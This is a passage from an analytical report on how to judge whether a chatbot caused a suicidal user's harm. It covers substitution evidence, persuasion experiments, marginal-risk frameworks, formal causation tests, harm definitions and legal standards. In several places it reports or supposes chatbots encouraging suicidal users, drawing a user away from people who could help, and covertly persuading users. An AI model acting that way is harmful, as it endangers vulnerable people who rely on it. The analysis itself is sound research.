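The best evidence on how readily suicidal people find substitutes comes from means restriction, which makes it physically harder to attempt suicide. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of places where many people had died and authorities then restricted access. Deaths at those places fell by 91%. Deaths at other places of the same kind, both nearby and further away, stayed almost exactly level, though they should have risen if everyone had gone elsewhere. At places of other or unspecified kinds, deaths rose by 19%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 58% rise. Overall, deaths by the same method fell by 23%.

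These results are strong evidence against complete substitution, but they do not show that fewer people died by suicide in total. Total suicides fell by an estimated 3%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. The effect of even a very successful measure would be hard to detect in that total. In Australia, for instance, such places account for about 1% of suicides.

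Other reviews have found more switching. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews and found mixed results on switching. In one of them, deaths fell by 86% at the restricted places and rose by 44% at others nearby. The fall was larger in number because far more people had been dying at the restricted places, and Too and colleagues note that this earlier analysis found an overall reduction in deaths by the method concerned. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, mostly for weaknesses in how the reviewers had planned and documented their work.

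Timing may explain why many people do not switch to another method. According to a 2021 systematic review of means restriction, many suicide attempts are impulsive, and people often give up when their intended method is unavailable. An obstacle can also delay an attempt, which improves the person's chance of surviving and recovering. This matters for the last of the four claims because a user who would have found the same material a week later might have been in a different state of mind by then.

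These studies are only loosely comparable to chatbot cases. Someone who finds a place closed off has to make a new plan and perhaps travel, while someone refused by a chatbot can open another tab. Substitution is therefore probably more common online than in these studies. The studies still undermine the assumption that a person determined enough to ask a chatbot about suicide would always have found another way.

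### What a forum would have done

Some of the websites a user might otherwise have turned to appear to be harmful. *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (2026) followed young people in the United States over several surveys. Among those who had not previously reported suicidal thoughts, 33.4% of persistent visitors to websites encouraging self-harm later reported them, compared with 21.3% of those who had never visited such sites. These figures adjust for other differences between the groups. The rate was 28.5% among people who had only recently started visiting, but the difference from non-visitors could have been due to chance. The gap was wider for self-injury, at 25.7% of persistent visitors and 10.2% of non-visitors, and recent visitors also had a clearly higher rate than non-visitors.

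Part of the gap may come from existing differences between people who visit these sites and people who don't. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* (2026) summarises earlier surveys in which people who had gone online for suicide-related reasons reported more suicidal thoughts than people who had not. In one survey, they also reported less family support. The American researchers reduced this problem by leaving out people who already had the outcome being studied, but a young person may be growing more distressed without yet having suicidal thoughts. The same problem affects research on chatbot users.

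*The Power of the Web* (2013), a review of research on young people, cites a study in which using discussion forums was associated with increases in suicidal thoughts, while using social networking sites was not. Dedicated support forums may help people. *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm and suicidal behaviour in young people* (2017) found mostly positive reports about them. In one of the better studies it covered, suicidal thoughts declined after people used a forum, although the researchers could not tell whether the forum was the reason.

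If the user would otherwise have gone to a forum, the baseline depends on the kind of forum. If it encouraged self-harm, the chatbot may have added little to the harm. If it was a moderated support group, the user might have been better off there than with no one to talk to, in which case the chatbot contributed more to the harm than a comparison with having no one would suggest.

### Information and conversation

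A user can find facts elsewhere more easily than a chatbot's personal replies. Joe Patrice made the same distinction in Above the Law's *ChatGPT Suicide Suit*. He thought it would be hard to impose a duty on OpenAI not to answer Adam Raine's factual questions, but he was far more troubled by the allegation that ChatGPT drew Raine away from the people who could have helped.

Little published research seems to compare chatbots' answers about suicide directly with what a search engine returns for the same question. Cantor and colleagues recorded whether chatbots answered, but did not test search engines. Campbell and colleagues asked several chatbots similar questions in 2023 and 2024. The later answers contained more information on every aspect of suicide, including its lethality, and emphasized the US crisis line more. A useful comparison with search engines would have to measure both detail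 and emphasis on help, since more detail could make a chatbot more dangerous than a search page and more emphasis on help could make it safer.

A web page can't always replace a chatbot's factual answer, because it is written for a general reader and a chatbot can apply the facts to one person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions. The larger difference is probably that a chatbot can hold a sustained conversation, which older search engines don't offer.

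The closest experiments on what conversation adds concern political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a text conversation in which either an AI system or a human tried to persuade them to support a policy. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The AI's added effect was almost three times as large when measured against the neutral chat as when measured against the debaters.

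An online forum is mostly ordinary people writing to one another, so the 8.2 points are weak evidence that a chatbot can be more influential than a forum. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another of their experiments, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did, so it influenced what people did as well as what they said.

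Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot and, for some of them, secretly instructed it to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had the same chatbot without the instruction, which is the baseline needed to assess a claim about a faulty feature. After eight weeks, the secret instruction had shifted support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

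The secret version had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of the participants it targeted never discussed basic income with it. A hidden tendency in a chatbot may therefore have little effect on users who rarely mention the subject it concerns, but someone who writes about suicide every day gives a tendency concerning suicide frequent chances to influence him.

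Both experiments differ greatly from such a case. The participants were not selected for being ill, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The chatbots also had instructions to persuade, and in the study by Velez and colleagues they argued against what people already thought. The chatbots in the lawsuits allegedly agreed with their users, which might have a stronger or a weaker effect. The experiments make it plausible that conversation adds something a search page lacks, but they do not show how much it adds for a person in crisis.

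### Marginal risk in the assessment of dangerous capabilities

Developers face a similar choice of baseline when they assess whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. They often ask about its "marginal risk". For models that anyone can download, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as the risk added by releasing the model compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies.

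*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to estimate how much difference AI makes to the harm attackers do. The first step is to estimate the harm they would do with little or no AI, based on how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then estimate how much a model with given test scores would change each figure. Other researchers measure the difference directly by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, and comparing how well they do.

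Asking what the user would have done without the chatbot follows the same reasoning as the argument from substitution. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. It also says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Whether the subject is weapons or suicide, a developer that says "they could have found it elsewhere" without checking is making an assumption.

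These methods are better suited to information and technical skills than to relationships. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules on marginal risk and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. It leaves persuasion to other policies, so these rules do not govern how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal user.

### A baseline that climbs

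If every company compares its product only with its rivals', the total risk can rise without anyone appearing responsible. Suppose the invented cohort starts with safe chatbots and 100 cases of serious self-harm a year. One company weakens a safeguard to keep its users talking, and the number rises to 110. A second company releases a looser design, which it compares with the first company's, and the number rises to 120. After three more steps like these, it reaches 150. Together the companies have added 50 cases a year, though each can truthfully say that it added only 10.

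Comparisons between equally faulty products are worse still. Suppose that five chatbots all have the same fault and that anyone who left one would move to another. Withdrawing any one of them would then prevent no cases, so each company's marginal contribution would be zero, although repairing all five would prevent 50. (The but-for test has the same difficulty with backup causes.)

The *International AI Safety Report* compares this process to a frog staying in slowly heating water. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "slippery slope". They are most worried about downloadable models, because a company cannot withdraw them after release and each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Companies also have a motive to underestimate their own share. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,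 discuss a clause in Anthropic's earlier safety policy that let the company relax its precautions if competitors lacked similar ones. They argue that relying on the clause would have given the company an incentive to claim that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the comparison with rivals is still useful for working out what one company's decision would change. If a fairly careful company withdrew its chatbot and its users moved to a more dangerous one, more people might be harmed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this argument to catastrophic risks, warning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

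To meet this objection, a chatbot has to be compared with a fixed standard as well as with its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable and then judge each addition against that level, which stays the same when products get worse. Raman and colleagues would allow comparisons with other models, but never as the only baseline.

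Both companies' policies partly address this problem. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the combined risk from everyone's models. If this marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI allows itself to relax a safeguard after a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and if it announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. The last condition alone would not stop risk from rising, since a company can stay slightly more protective than a rival whose standards keep falling. The condition on overall risk is a stronger restraint, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

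For ordinary chatbots, the safer version can serve as the fixed standard. In the invented cohort, a developer whose fault accounts for 50 cases could not reduce that number by pointing out that its rivals' chatbots have the same fault. A regulator would still want to know how many users would switch. If five chatbots were equally faulty, an order against one company might prevent no cases, while a rule covering all five could prevent 50.

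## Tests for whether the chatbot caused one person's harm

Leo, an invented user, is 24 and has had suicidal thoughts since his teens. One night he tells a chatbot that he is thinking of ending his life. The chatbot encourages him, and within the hour he attempts suicide. He survives with lasting injuries. His phone holds a link to a forum whose members would have encouraged him in much the same way, but he did not open it that night.

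Because the case is invented, it can include facts that nobody could know about a real person. If nobody had encouraged Leo, he would have gone to sleep. But if the chatbot alone had declined to encourage him, he would have opened the forum and made the attempt anyway, with the same injuries.

### Backup causes and joint causes

Under the but-for test, the chatbot's encouragement was a cause only if Leo would not have attempted suicide without it. If the baseline is a chatbot that declines to encourage him, Leo would still have opened the forum and made the attempt, so the encouragement was not a cause.

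The forum also fails the test, since the attempt happened without it. Leo's suicidal thoughts pass, because without them he would not have wanted encouragement. Of the three, only his suicidal thoughts count as a cause under the test, even though he would have slept through the night if nobody had encouraged him.

Philosophers call this preemption: one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives the standard example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say that she broke it and Billy didn't.

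In overdetermination, by contrast, both causes act. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match there, and either alone would have burned it down. Leo's case would be like this if he had read encouragement from both the chatbot and the forum on the same evening and either alone had been enough.

Under the but-for test, the chatbot is not a cause in either situation, but the developer's argument differs between them. If Leo never opened the forum, the developer is relying on material that never reached him. If he read both the forum and the chatbot's messages, the developer is relying on material that did harm him, which is little reason to think the chatbot's words had no effect. A strict but-for test would also let the developer and the forum's owner each escape responsibility by blaming the other.

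### Describing the harm more exactly

One way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the harm by when and how it happened. *Causes and Explanations*, an early account of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, does this for the bottle by treating "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock" as different outcomes. If Leo's harm is "an attempt at 11.40 p.m., after reading the chatbot's reply", it would not have occurred without the chatbot. The forum would have led to a different event, an attempt some time after midnight.

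If the description of the harm includes its exact time, almost anything can count as a cause. Suppose Leo's sister had phoned at 11.30 and kept him talking, so that he made the attempt at midnight. Without her call he would not have made an attempt at midnight, so she would count as a cause of it, although she only delayed it. Including the manner creates another problem, because writing "after reading the chatbot's reply" into the description assumes what the test was supposed to decide.

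Timing still matters when the difference is large. If the forum would have led Leo to attempt suicide half an hour later, he lost very little. If it would have taken a month, he lost that month and perhaps much more, since a suicidal crisis can pass in that time.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which doesn't require such exact descriptions. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, as described in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. Wright calls this weak necessity, because the condition still counts as a cause if some other set would also have been enough. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the result would not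 have happened without the condition.

In Leo's case, the conditions were that he had suicidal thoughts, was alone and awake, and had read the chatbot's encouragement. We assume these were together enough for the attempt. Without the chatbot's encouragement, the other conditions were not enough, so the chatbot was a cause. His illness was a cause for the same reason, much as in Rothman and Greenland's model of component causes. The forum was not a cause, because he read nothing on it and its encouragement was therefore not among the conditions. If he had read encouragement from both, each would have belonged to its own set of sufficient conditions, and both would have been causes.

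A developer's lawyer could object that the forum was available that night and Leo was ready to open it. Together with his illness, these facts made an attempt certain by one route or another, so they seem to form a sufficient set that includes the forum. The test would then count the forum as a cause alongside the chatbot, which is absurd because nobody opened it. Defenders of the test can reply that a set counts only if the process it describes ran to its end, and the process involving the forum never began. That is reasonable, but it means we have to know which process was at work before we can apply the test. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, complains that definitions in ordinary English leave terms such as "sufficient condition" open to interpretation, and he offers a mathematical definition.

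### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, start from a model, which is a list of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. Leo's illness can stay in the background, and three variables are enough:

- C is 1 if the chatbot encourages Leo, and 0 otherwise.
- F is 1 if Leo consults the forum, and 0 otherwise.
- A is 1 if Leo attempts suicide, and 0 otherwise.

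He goes to the forum only if the chatbot does not encourage him, so F = 1 − C. Encouragement from either source is enough, so A = max(C, F), the larger of the two values. On the night itself, C = 1, so F = 0 and A = 1.

Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, the chatbot's encouragement caused the attempt if three conditions hold. First, the encouragement and the attempt must both have happened. Second, the attempt must not have happened without the encouragement when some set of other variables, possibly empty, is held at the values they actually had. Third, the cause must have no superfluous parts, so "the chatbot encouraged him and it was raining" does not count.

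If the set of variables held fixed is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Changing C to 0 makes F equal to 1, and A stays at 1. But the definition also lets us hold F at its actual value, which is 0 because Leo did not consult the forum. Changing C to 0 then gives A = max(0, 0) = 0, so the chatbot was a cause. The forum's availability was not a cause. The chatbot had already encouraged Leo, so A would still have been 1 if the forum had been offline, whichever other variables were held at their actual values.

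If Leo had read both sources, F would be 1 whatever the chatbot did, so changing C alone would leave A at 1. Preventing the attempt would require changing both C and F. The 2015 definition therefore treats the pair as the cause and each source as "part of a cause", whereas two earlier versions treated each source as a cause.

One objection is that keeping the forum at "not consulted" is unrealistic, because we have assumed that Leo would have opened it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar worry about the rocks in *Responsibility and Blame*. If Billy's aim is perfect, we may not want to consider a situation in which he throws, Suzy doesn't, and his rock still misses the bottle.

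The best answer is that the calculation models causation along one path, here from the chatbot's reply to the attempt, rather than predicting an outcome. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes fixing the variables off a path as a way to do this. The method is useful for working out what happened to Leo, but not what would have happened to him otherwise.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern (2014) points out that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value shows which cause was at work. If two people fired at a victim, for instance, the side the bullet entered may show whose shot was fatal. In Leo's case, a browser history with no visit to the forum would likewise show which cause was at work.

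### Degrees of responsibility

These tests identify which conditions are causes, but not how much each contributed. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before the result depended on any single vote, so each of the 11 voters has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election, no change is needed, so each of the winner's six voters has responsibility 1. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because one fact, Billy's throw, would have to change before the outcome depended on her throw.

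By the same reasoning, the chatbot's responsibility is 1/2, because the attempt would have depended on the chatbot if the forum had been unavailable. If ten such forums had been available, it would be 1/11. But the formula counts only changes from what actually happened. The user did not consult the forum, and if we may hold that fact fixed, nothing needs to change and the chatbot's responsibility is 1, however many forums there are. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a variant that also counts the variables held at their actual values, which makes Suzy's responsibility 1/2 again.

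A court could not use these numbers to divide damages, because they do not have to add up to 1. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election, for example, have a combined responsibility of 6. It would also be odd if a developer became less responsible because other people had opened nine more harmful forums.

Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so they do not claim that it measures moral responsibility. They also define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations that a person thought possible, or should have thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a developer's blame would depend on what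 it should have known before release about how its chatbot might reply to someone like Leo.

### Whether the chatbot harmed Leo

Even if the chatbot caused the attempt, some philosophers would deny that it harmed Leo. On the counterfactual comparative account, a decision harms a person if and only if they would have been better off without it (described in Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*). Leo would have been no better off, so on this account the chatbot did not harm him.

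In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give a counterexample in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp misidentified as a rebel camp, just before the rebels would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems clear that the bombing harmed them. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than some default level of well-being and worse than the outcome of an alternative action. Because they use the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, an action can count as harm even if a backup cause would have led to the same outcome.

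*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm by taking the person's default level of well-being or their level under the alternative, whichever is lower, and subtracting their actual level. As an invented example, suppose that the alternative is an ordinary night, worth 0.6 to Leo on a scale from 0 to 1 given his illness, and that the night of the attempt is worth 0.1. If the default is perfect health, or 1, the harm is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The 0.4 he had already lost through his illness is not attributed to the developer. If the default is 0.3, because someone argues that a man so ill could expect no better, the harm is only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The definition does not settle which default is right, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default.

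It can also count too much as harm. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with either. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, compares each treatment with doing nothing. By that measure, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of the people it kills would have died anyway. Beckers and his co-authors count all 20%, because the treatment killed them before the disease could. But they also find that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die with it but would have been cured by treatment 2.

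Richens and his co-authors object that this compares every action with the best one available. If we judged chatbots that way, a harmless but unhelpful reply would count as harming Leo whenever a better reply would have saved him.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a paper also called *Counterfactual Harm*, criticise the practice of ranking options by how many people would have done better under another option. They invent three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

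| Option | Invented results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form; 1/6 recover without side effects |

They rank latent tuberculosis above both resistant forms. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the ranking is circular. This can happen because the method counts how many people do better or worse but ignores by how much. It also requires knowing how the same patient would have done under two treatments, which no trial can show.

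Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give every outcome a score and compare the average score under each option. Trials can estimate these averages, and comparing them cannot rank the options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. However, someone has to choose the scores, and they show that two sets of scores that rank the outcomes identically can rank the treatments in opposite orders. Averages suit a developer choosing between designs for a million users, but they cannot show whether the chatbot harmed Leo.

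### California's jury instructions

California jurors apply a simpler standard. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), they decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. A remote or trivial factor does not count, but the conduct need not be the only cause. The state's supreme court has held that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor.

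The instruction ends with an optional sentence in brackets that states the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges should omit the sentence when several forces operated independently at the same time and each was enough to cause the harm. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds* (2017), for example, an appeal court approved leaving it out in a case about cigarettes. In other cases the jury may need to hear it. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the carmaker had evidence that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles even without the alleged defect, and the supreme court held that the trial judge should have given the jury a specific instruction on that theory.

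If Leo had read both sources, the judge should therefore omit the bracketed sentence, and the jury could find that the chatbot was a substantial factor. If he never opened the forum, the exception does not seem to apply, because the forum was not acting on him. The jury would then hear the sentence, and Leo would lose if jurors believed that without the chatbot he would have opened the forum, with the same result. Strangely, the developer does better when its chatbot was the only thing that encouraged him. His lawyers could reply that a later attempt, prompted by strangers on a forum, would not have been "the same harm".

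Prior illness is a weaker defence than substitution under these rules. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm is responsible even if another person, event or condition was also a substantial factor. Leo's suicidal thoughts would presumably count as such a condition. The instruction applies only to negligence, so a judge would have to adapt it for claims that the chatbot was a defective product.

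California has a looser rule for asbestos, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025). A plaintiff can win by showing a reasonable medical probability that the defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer, without proving that the defendant's fibres started the disease. Courts adopted this rule because asbestos cancers take a long time to appear and many workers were exposed to several brands. A similar problem may arise when someone has used three chatbots and several forums for a year, although chat logs, unlike asbestos fibres, record dates and sources. Judges may give this instruction only in asbestos cases.

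### The Molly Russell inquest

An English coroner did not have to apply the but-for test to find that online material contributed to a death. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and other platforms. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that this material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He treated her illness and the material as joint contributors, formally concluding that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

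Coroners ask whether something probably made more than a minimal, negligible or trivial contribution to a death. This test resembles the Californian instruction without its bracketed sentence. Walker did not have to decide whether Molly would have found similar material elsewhere, but he noted that the platforms' algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking. That makes substitution less plausible, as in Mathias Habib's case if his family's account is right.

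If Leo had died in England, a coroner could have made a similar finding about the chatbot without deciding whether he would have opened the forum. His family could not have got damages that way, because a coroner's conclusion may not appear to decide civil liability.

### "Someone else would have done it"

A developer that escapes liability may still have acted wrongly. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse in his title, which a scientist might use to justify taking a job in weapons research that someone else would otherwise take.

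Glover's best-known example is about the related excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that even an unnoticeable share of a harm must count.

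The same reasoning applies to backup causes. Suppose Leo had read encouragement from both the chatbot and the forum, and would have gone to sleep if neither had encouraged him. If "the other would have done it" excused one of them, it would excuse both, and nobody would have wronged him. That is not a good excuse, because it would clear everyone who took part in a serious wrong.

The strongest reply is that refusing to take part may achieve nothing, or make things worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research. If George turns it down, the job will go to a man who will pursue the work more eagerly. Williams used the case against the view that only consequences matter, but people who hold that view can say that George should take the job. The argument against withdrawing a fairly careful chatbot has the same form, since its users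 might move to a more dangerous one.

This reply works best when the only options are to take part or to stay out, but the developer could also have kept the chatbot running and stopped it from encouraging suicide. That would not have saved Leo, but the developer could not have known about his forum, and other users whom the chatbot encouraged may not have had a similar one. The reply also addresses what someone should do, not what they owe afterwards. A thief who steals a wallet just before another thief can take it still has to give it back.

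### What chat logs can prove

A real case needs evidence in place of the assumptions about Leo, and much of it will come from chat logs. Logs are good evidence of who first mentioned suicide, what the chatbot wrote and when the user stopped replying. A browser history can also show whether the user opened the forum. The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition rely mainly on facts of this kind, though someone still has to judge whether the chatbot's words influenced the user.

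For the but-for test, a court also has to work out what Leo would have done if the chatbot had declined. No log records that, but his earlier behaviour may help. Suppose that on five previous nights the chatbot declined to encourage him and gave him a crisis number, and each time he stopped writing and did not open the forum. This suggests that he would not have opened it on the sixth night either, unless he had become more desperate. If he had gone straight to the forum each time, the developer would have the better argument. What he wrote about his intentions is also evidence, but people often mispredict what they will do.

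Investigators could also give a safer version of the chatbot the conversation up to the disputed reply and see what it writes, much as the DelusionEval researchers did with real transcripts. But this reconstructs only one reply. Leo's next message responded to the original reply, so investigators would have to guess what he would have written instead, how the chatbot would have answered, and so on for the rest of the night.

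Bellot and colleagues demonstrate a similar problem with AI systems. In one of their examples, two models of how a medical AI understands the world fit all its observed behaviour equally well, but lead to opposite treatment decisions when a second drug has altered a patient's blood pressure. Although this result is about AI systems, two explanations of Leo's behaviour could also fit his log equally well. He may have been determined to keep looking for permission until he found it, or he may have been ready to put the phone down if the chatbot had answered differently.

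Under the decisions that the Judicial Council of California quotes, he would need to show only that the chatbot's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm, and jurors could draw on ordinary human experience in deciding this. But if the evidence made the two explanations equally likely, the judge would have to direct a verdict for the developer.

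## Attributable fractions and the probability of causation

When a chat log fits two explanations of a suicide attempt equally well, rates from a large group of similar people may indicate which is more likely. Lawyers would like to use those rates to calculate the probability that the chatbot caused their client's harm, but the calculation depends on assumptions that experts and courts have often missed.

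### The attributable fraction

Let R₁ be the risk of serious self-harm among a chatbot's users, meaning the share of them who seriously harm themselves in a given period. Let R₀ be the risk that the same people would have had at the baseline. The relative risk, RR, is R₁/R₀. The chatbot adds R₁ − R₀ to the risk, and the attributable fraction among the exposed is this addition as a share of the total:

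(R₁ − R₀)/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR

In the invented cohort of 100,000 vulnerable users, 150 seriously harm themselves in a year. If they had all used forums, videos or search instead, 120 would have done so, so RR is 150/120 = 1.25 and the attributable fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 20%. If they had all used the safer version of the chatbot, there would have been 100 cases. Against that comparison, RR is 150/100 = 1.5 and the attributable fraction is 0.5/1.5 = 33%.

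So the chatbot's share is a fifth or a third depending on the baseline, and statistics cannot settle which baseline is right. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) gives an example from lawsuits in which public authorities tried to recover the cost of treating smokers. Tobacco companies could argue that smokers die early and so cost health services less. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence. As a matter of policy, they compare what happened with a world in which people live just as long but are healthier because they smoke less.

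A health ministry may want to know the chatbot's share of all cases in a population, including those among people who never use it. Let p be the share of the population that uses the chatbot, and suppose that everyone else has the baseline risk R₀. The average risk is then pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, of which the chatbot adds p(R₁ − R₀). Dividing the addition by the average, and both by R₀, gives the population attributable fraction:

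p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose the 100,000 users belong to a population of a million vulnerable people, and the other 900,000 use the safer version. There would be 900 cases among the 900,000 and 150 among the 100,000, or 1,050 in all. The faulty version adds 50 of them, or 4.8%. The formula gives the same answer with p = 0.1 and RR = 1.5. If half the population used the faulty version, the fraction would be 20%, and if everyone did, it would be 33%. A modest effect can therefore account for many cases if enough people use the product.

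None of these fractions is a fixed property of a chatbot. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) illustrates this with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains too much of one amino acid. In a population where everyone eats little of it, the gene's attributable fraction is close to zero. A chatbot's fraction would similarly depend on who uses it, what other risks they face and how much help they have.

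### Cases the chatbot only hastened

Greenland and Robins distinguished two meanings of "attributable". An excess case is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is any case to which the exposure contributed, so etiologic cases include all excess cases as well as those that the exposure only brought forward within the period.

In their example, a group of former soldiers had been exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. Two quite different histories could lie behind it:

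- The radiation caused mutations in six men, who fell ill as a result, and it had nothing to do with the other 18 cases. It contributed to 25% of the cases.
- The radiation brought every man's leukaemia forward by five years. The last six to fall ill would otherwise have done so after the study ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later within it. It contributed to 100% of the cases.

Researchers cannot tell which history is true by comparing 24 cases with 18, and studying more soldiers would not help. They would need to know how the radiation works in the body.

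Of the 150 cases in the chatbot cohort, 50 are excess cases compared with the safer version. The other 100 people would have harmed themselves during the year anyway, but the chatbot may have brought some of those attempts forward. If the chatbot protected nobody, it contributed to between 33% and 100% of the cases.

The excess fraction also depends on when the study ends. If the chatbot brings an attempt forward from November to March, the attempt is an excess case in a study that ends in June but not in one that ends in December. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. As far as anyone knows, rabies killed all of them, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

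*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an even smaller example, with two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies, and their twin dies later, before the study ends. Both twins in the other pair survive. Half of each group has died, so RR is 1 and the attributable fraction is 0%, although the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it or would have happened later. Courts using that definition need the etiologic fraction, but epidemiologists can usually estimate only the excess fraction. The difference between the two fractions could be large for suicide attempts, because a chatbot may change when someone makes an attempt.

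Neither fraction measures how much earlier the harm came, so Greenland and Robins recommend measuring lost time directly when timing is important. With a good comparison group, researchers can estimate how many healthy years people lost on average because of the exposure, without knowing whose illness it hastened. Neither fraction counts a psychotic episode that the chatbot made more severe without changing when it began, unless researchers also record when each person reached a given level of severity.

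### People helped and people harmed

The 30 extra cases compared with forums, videos or search are a net figure, which fits many combinations of people harmed and people protected, all of them invented here:

| Harmed by the chatbot | Protected by it | Would have harmed themselves either way | Share of the 150 cases that the chatbot caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 120 | 20% |
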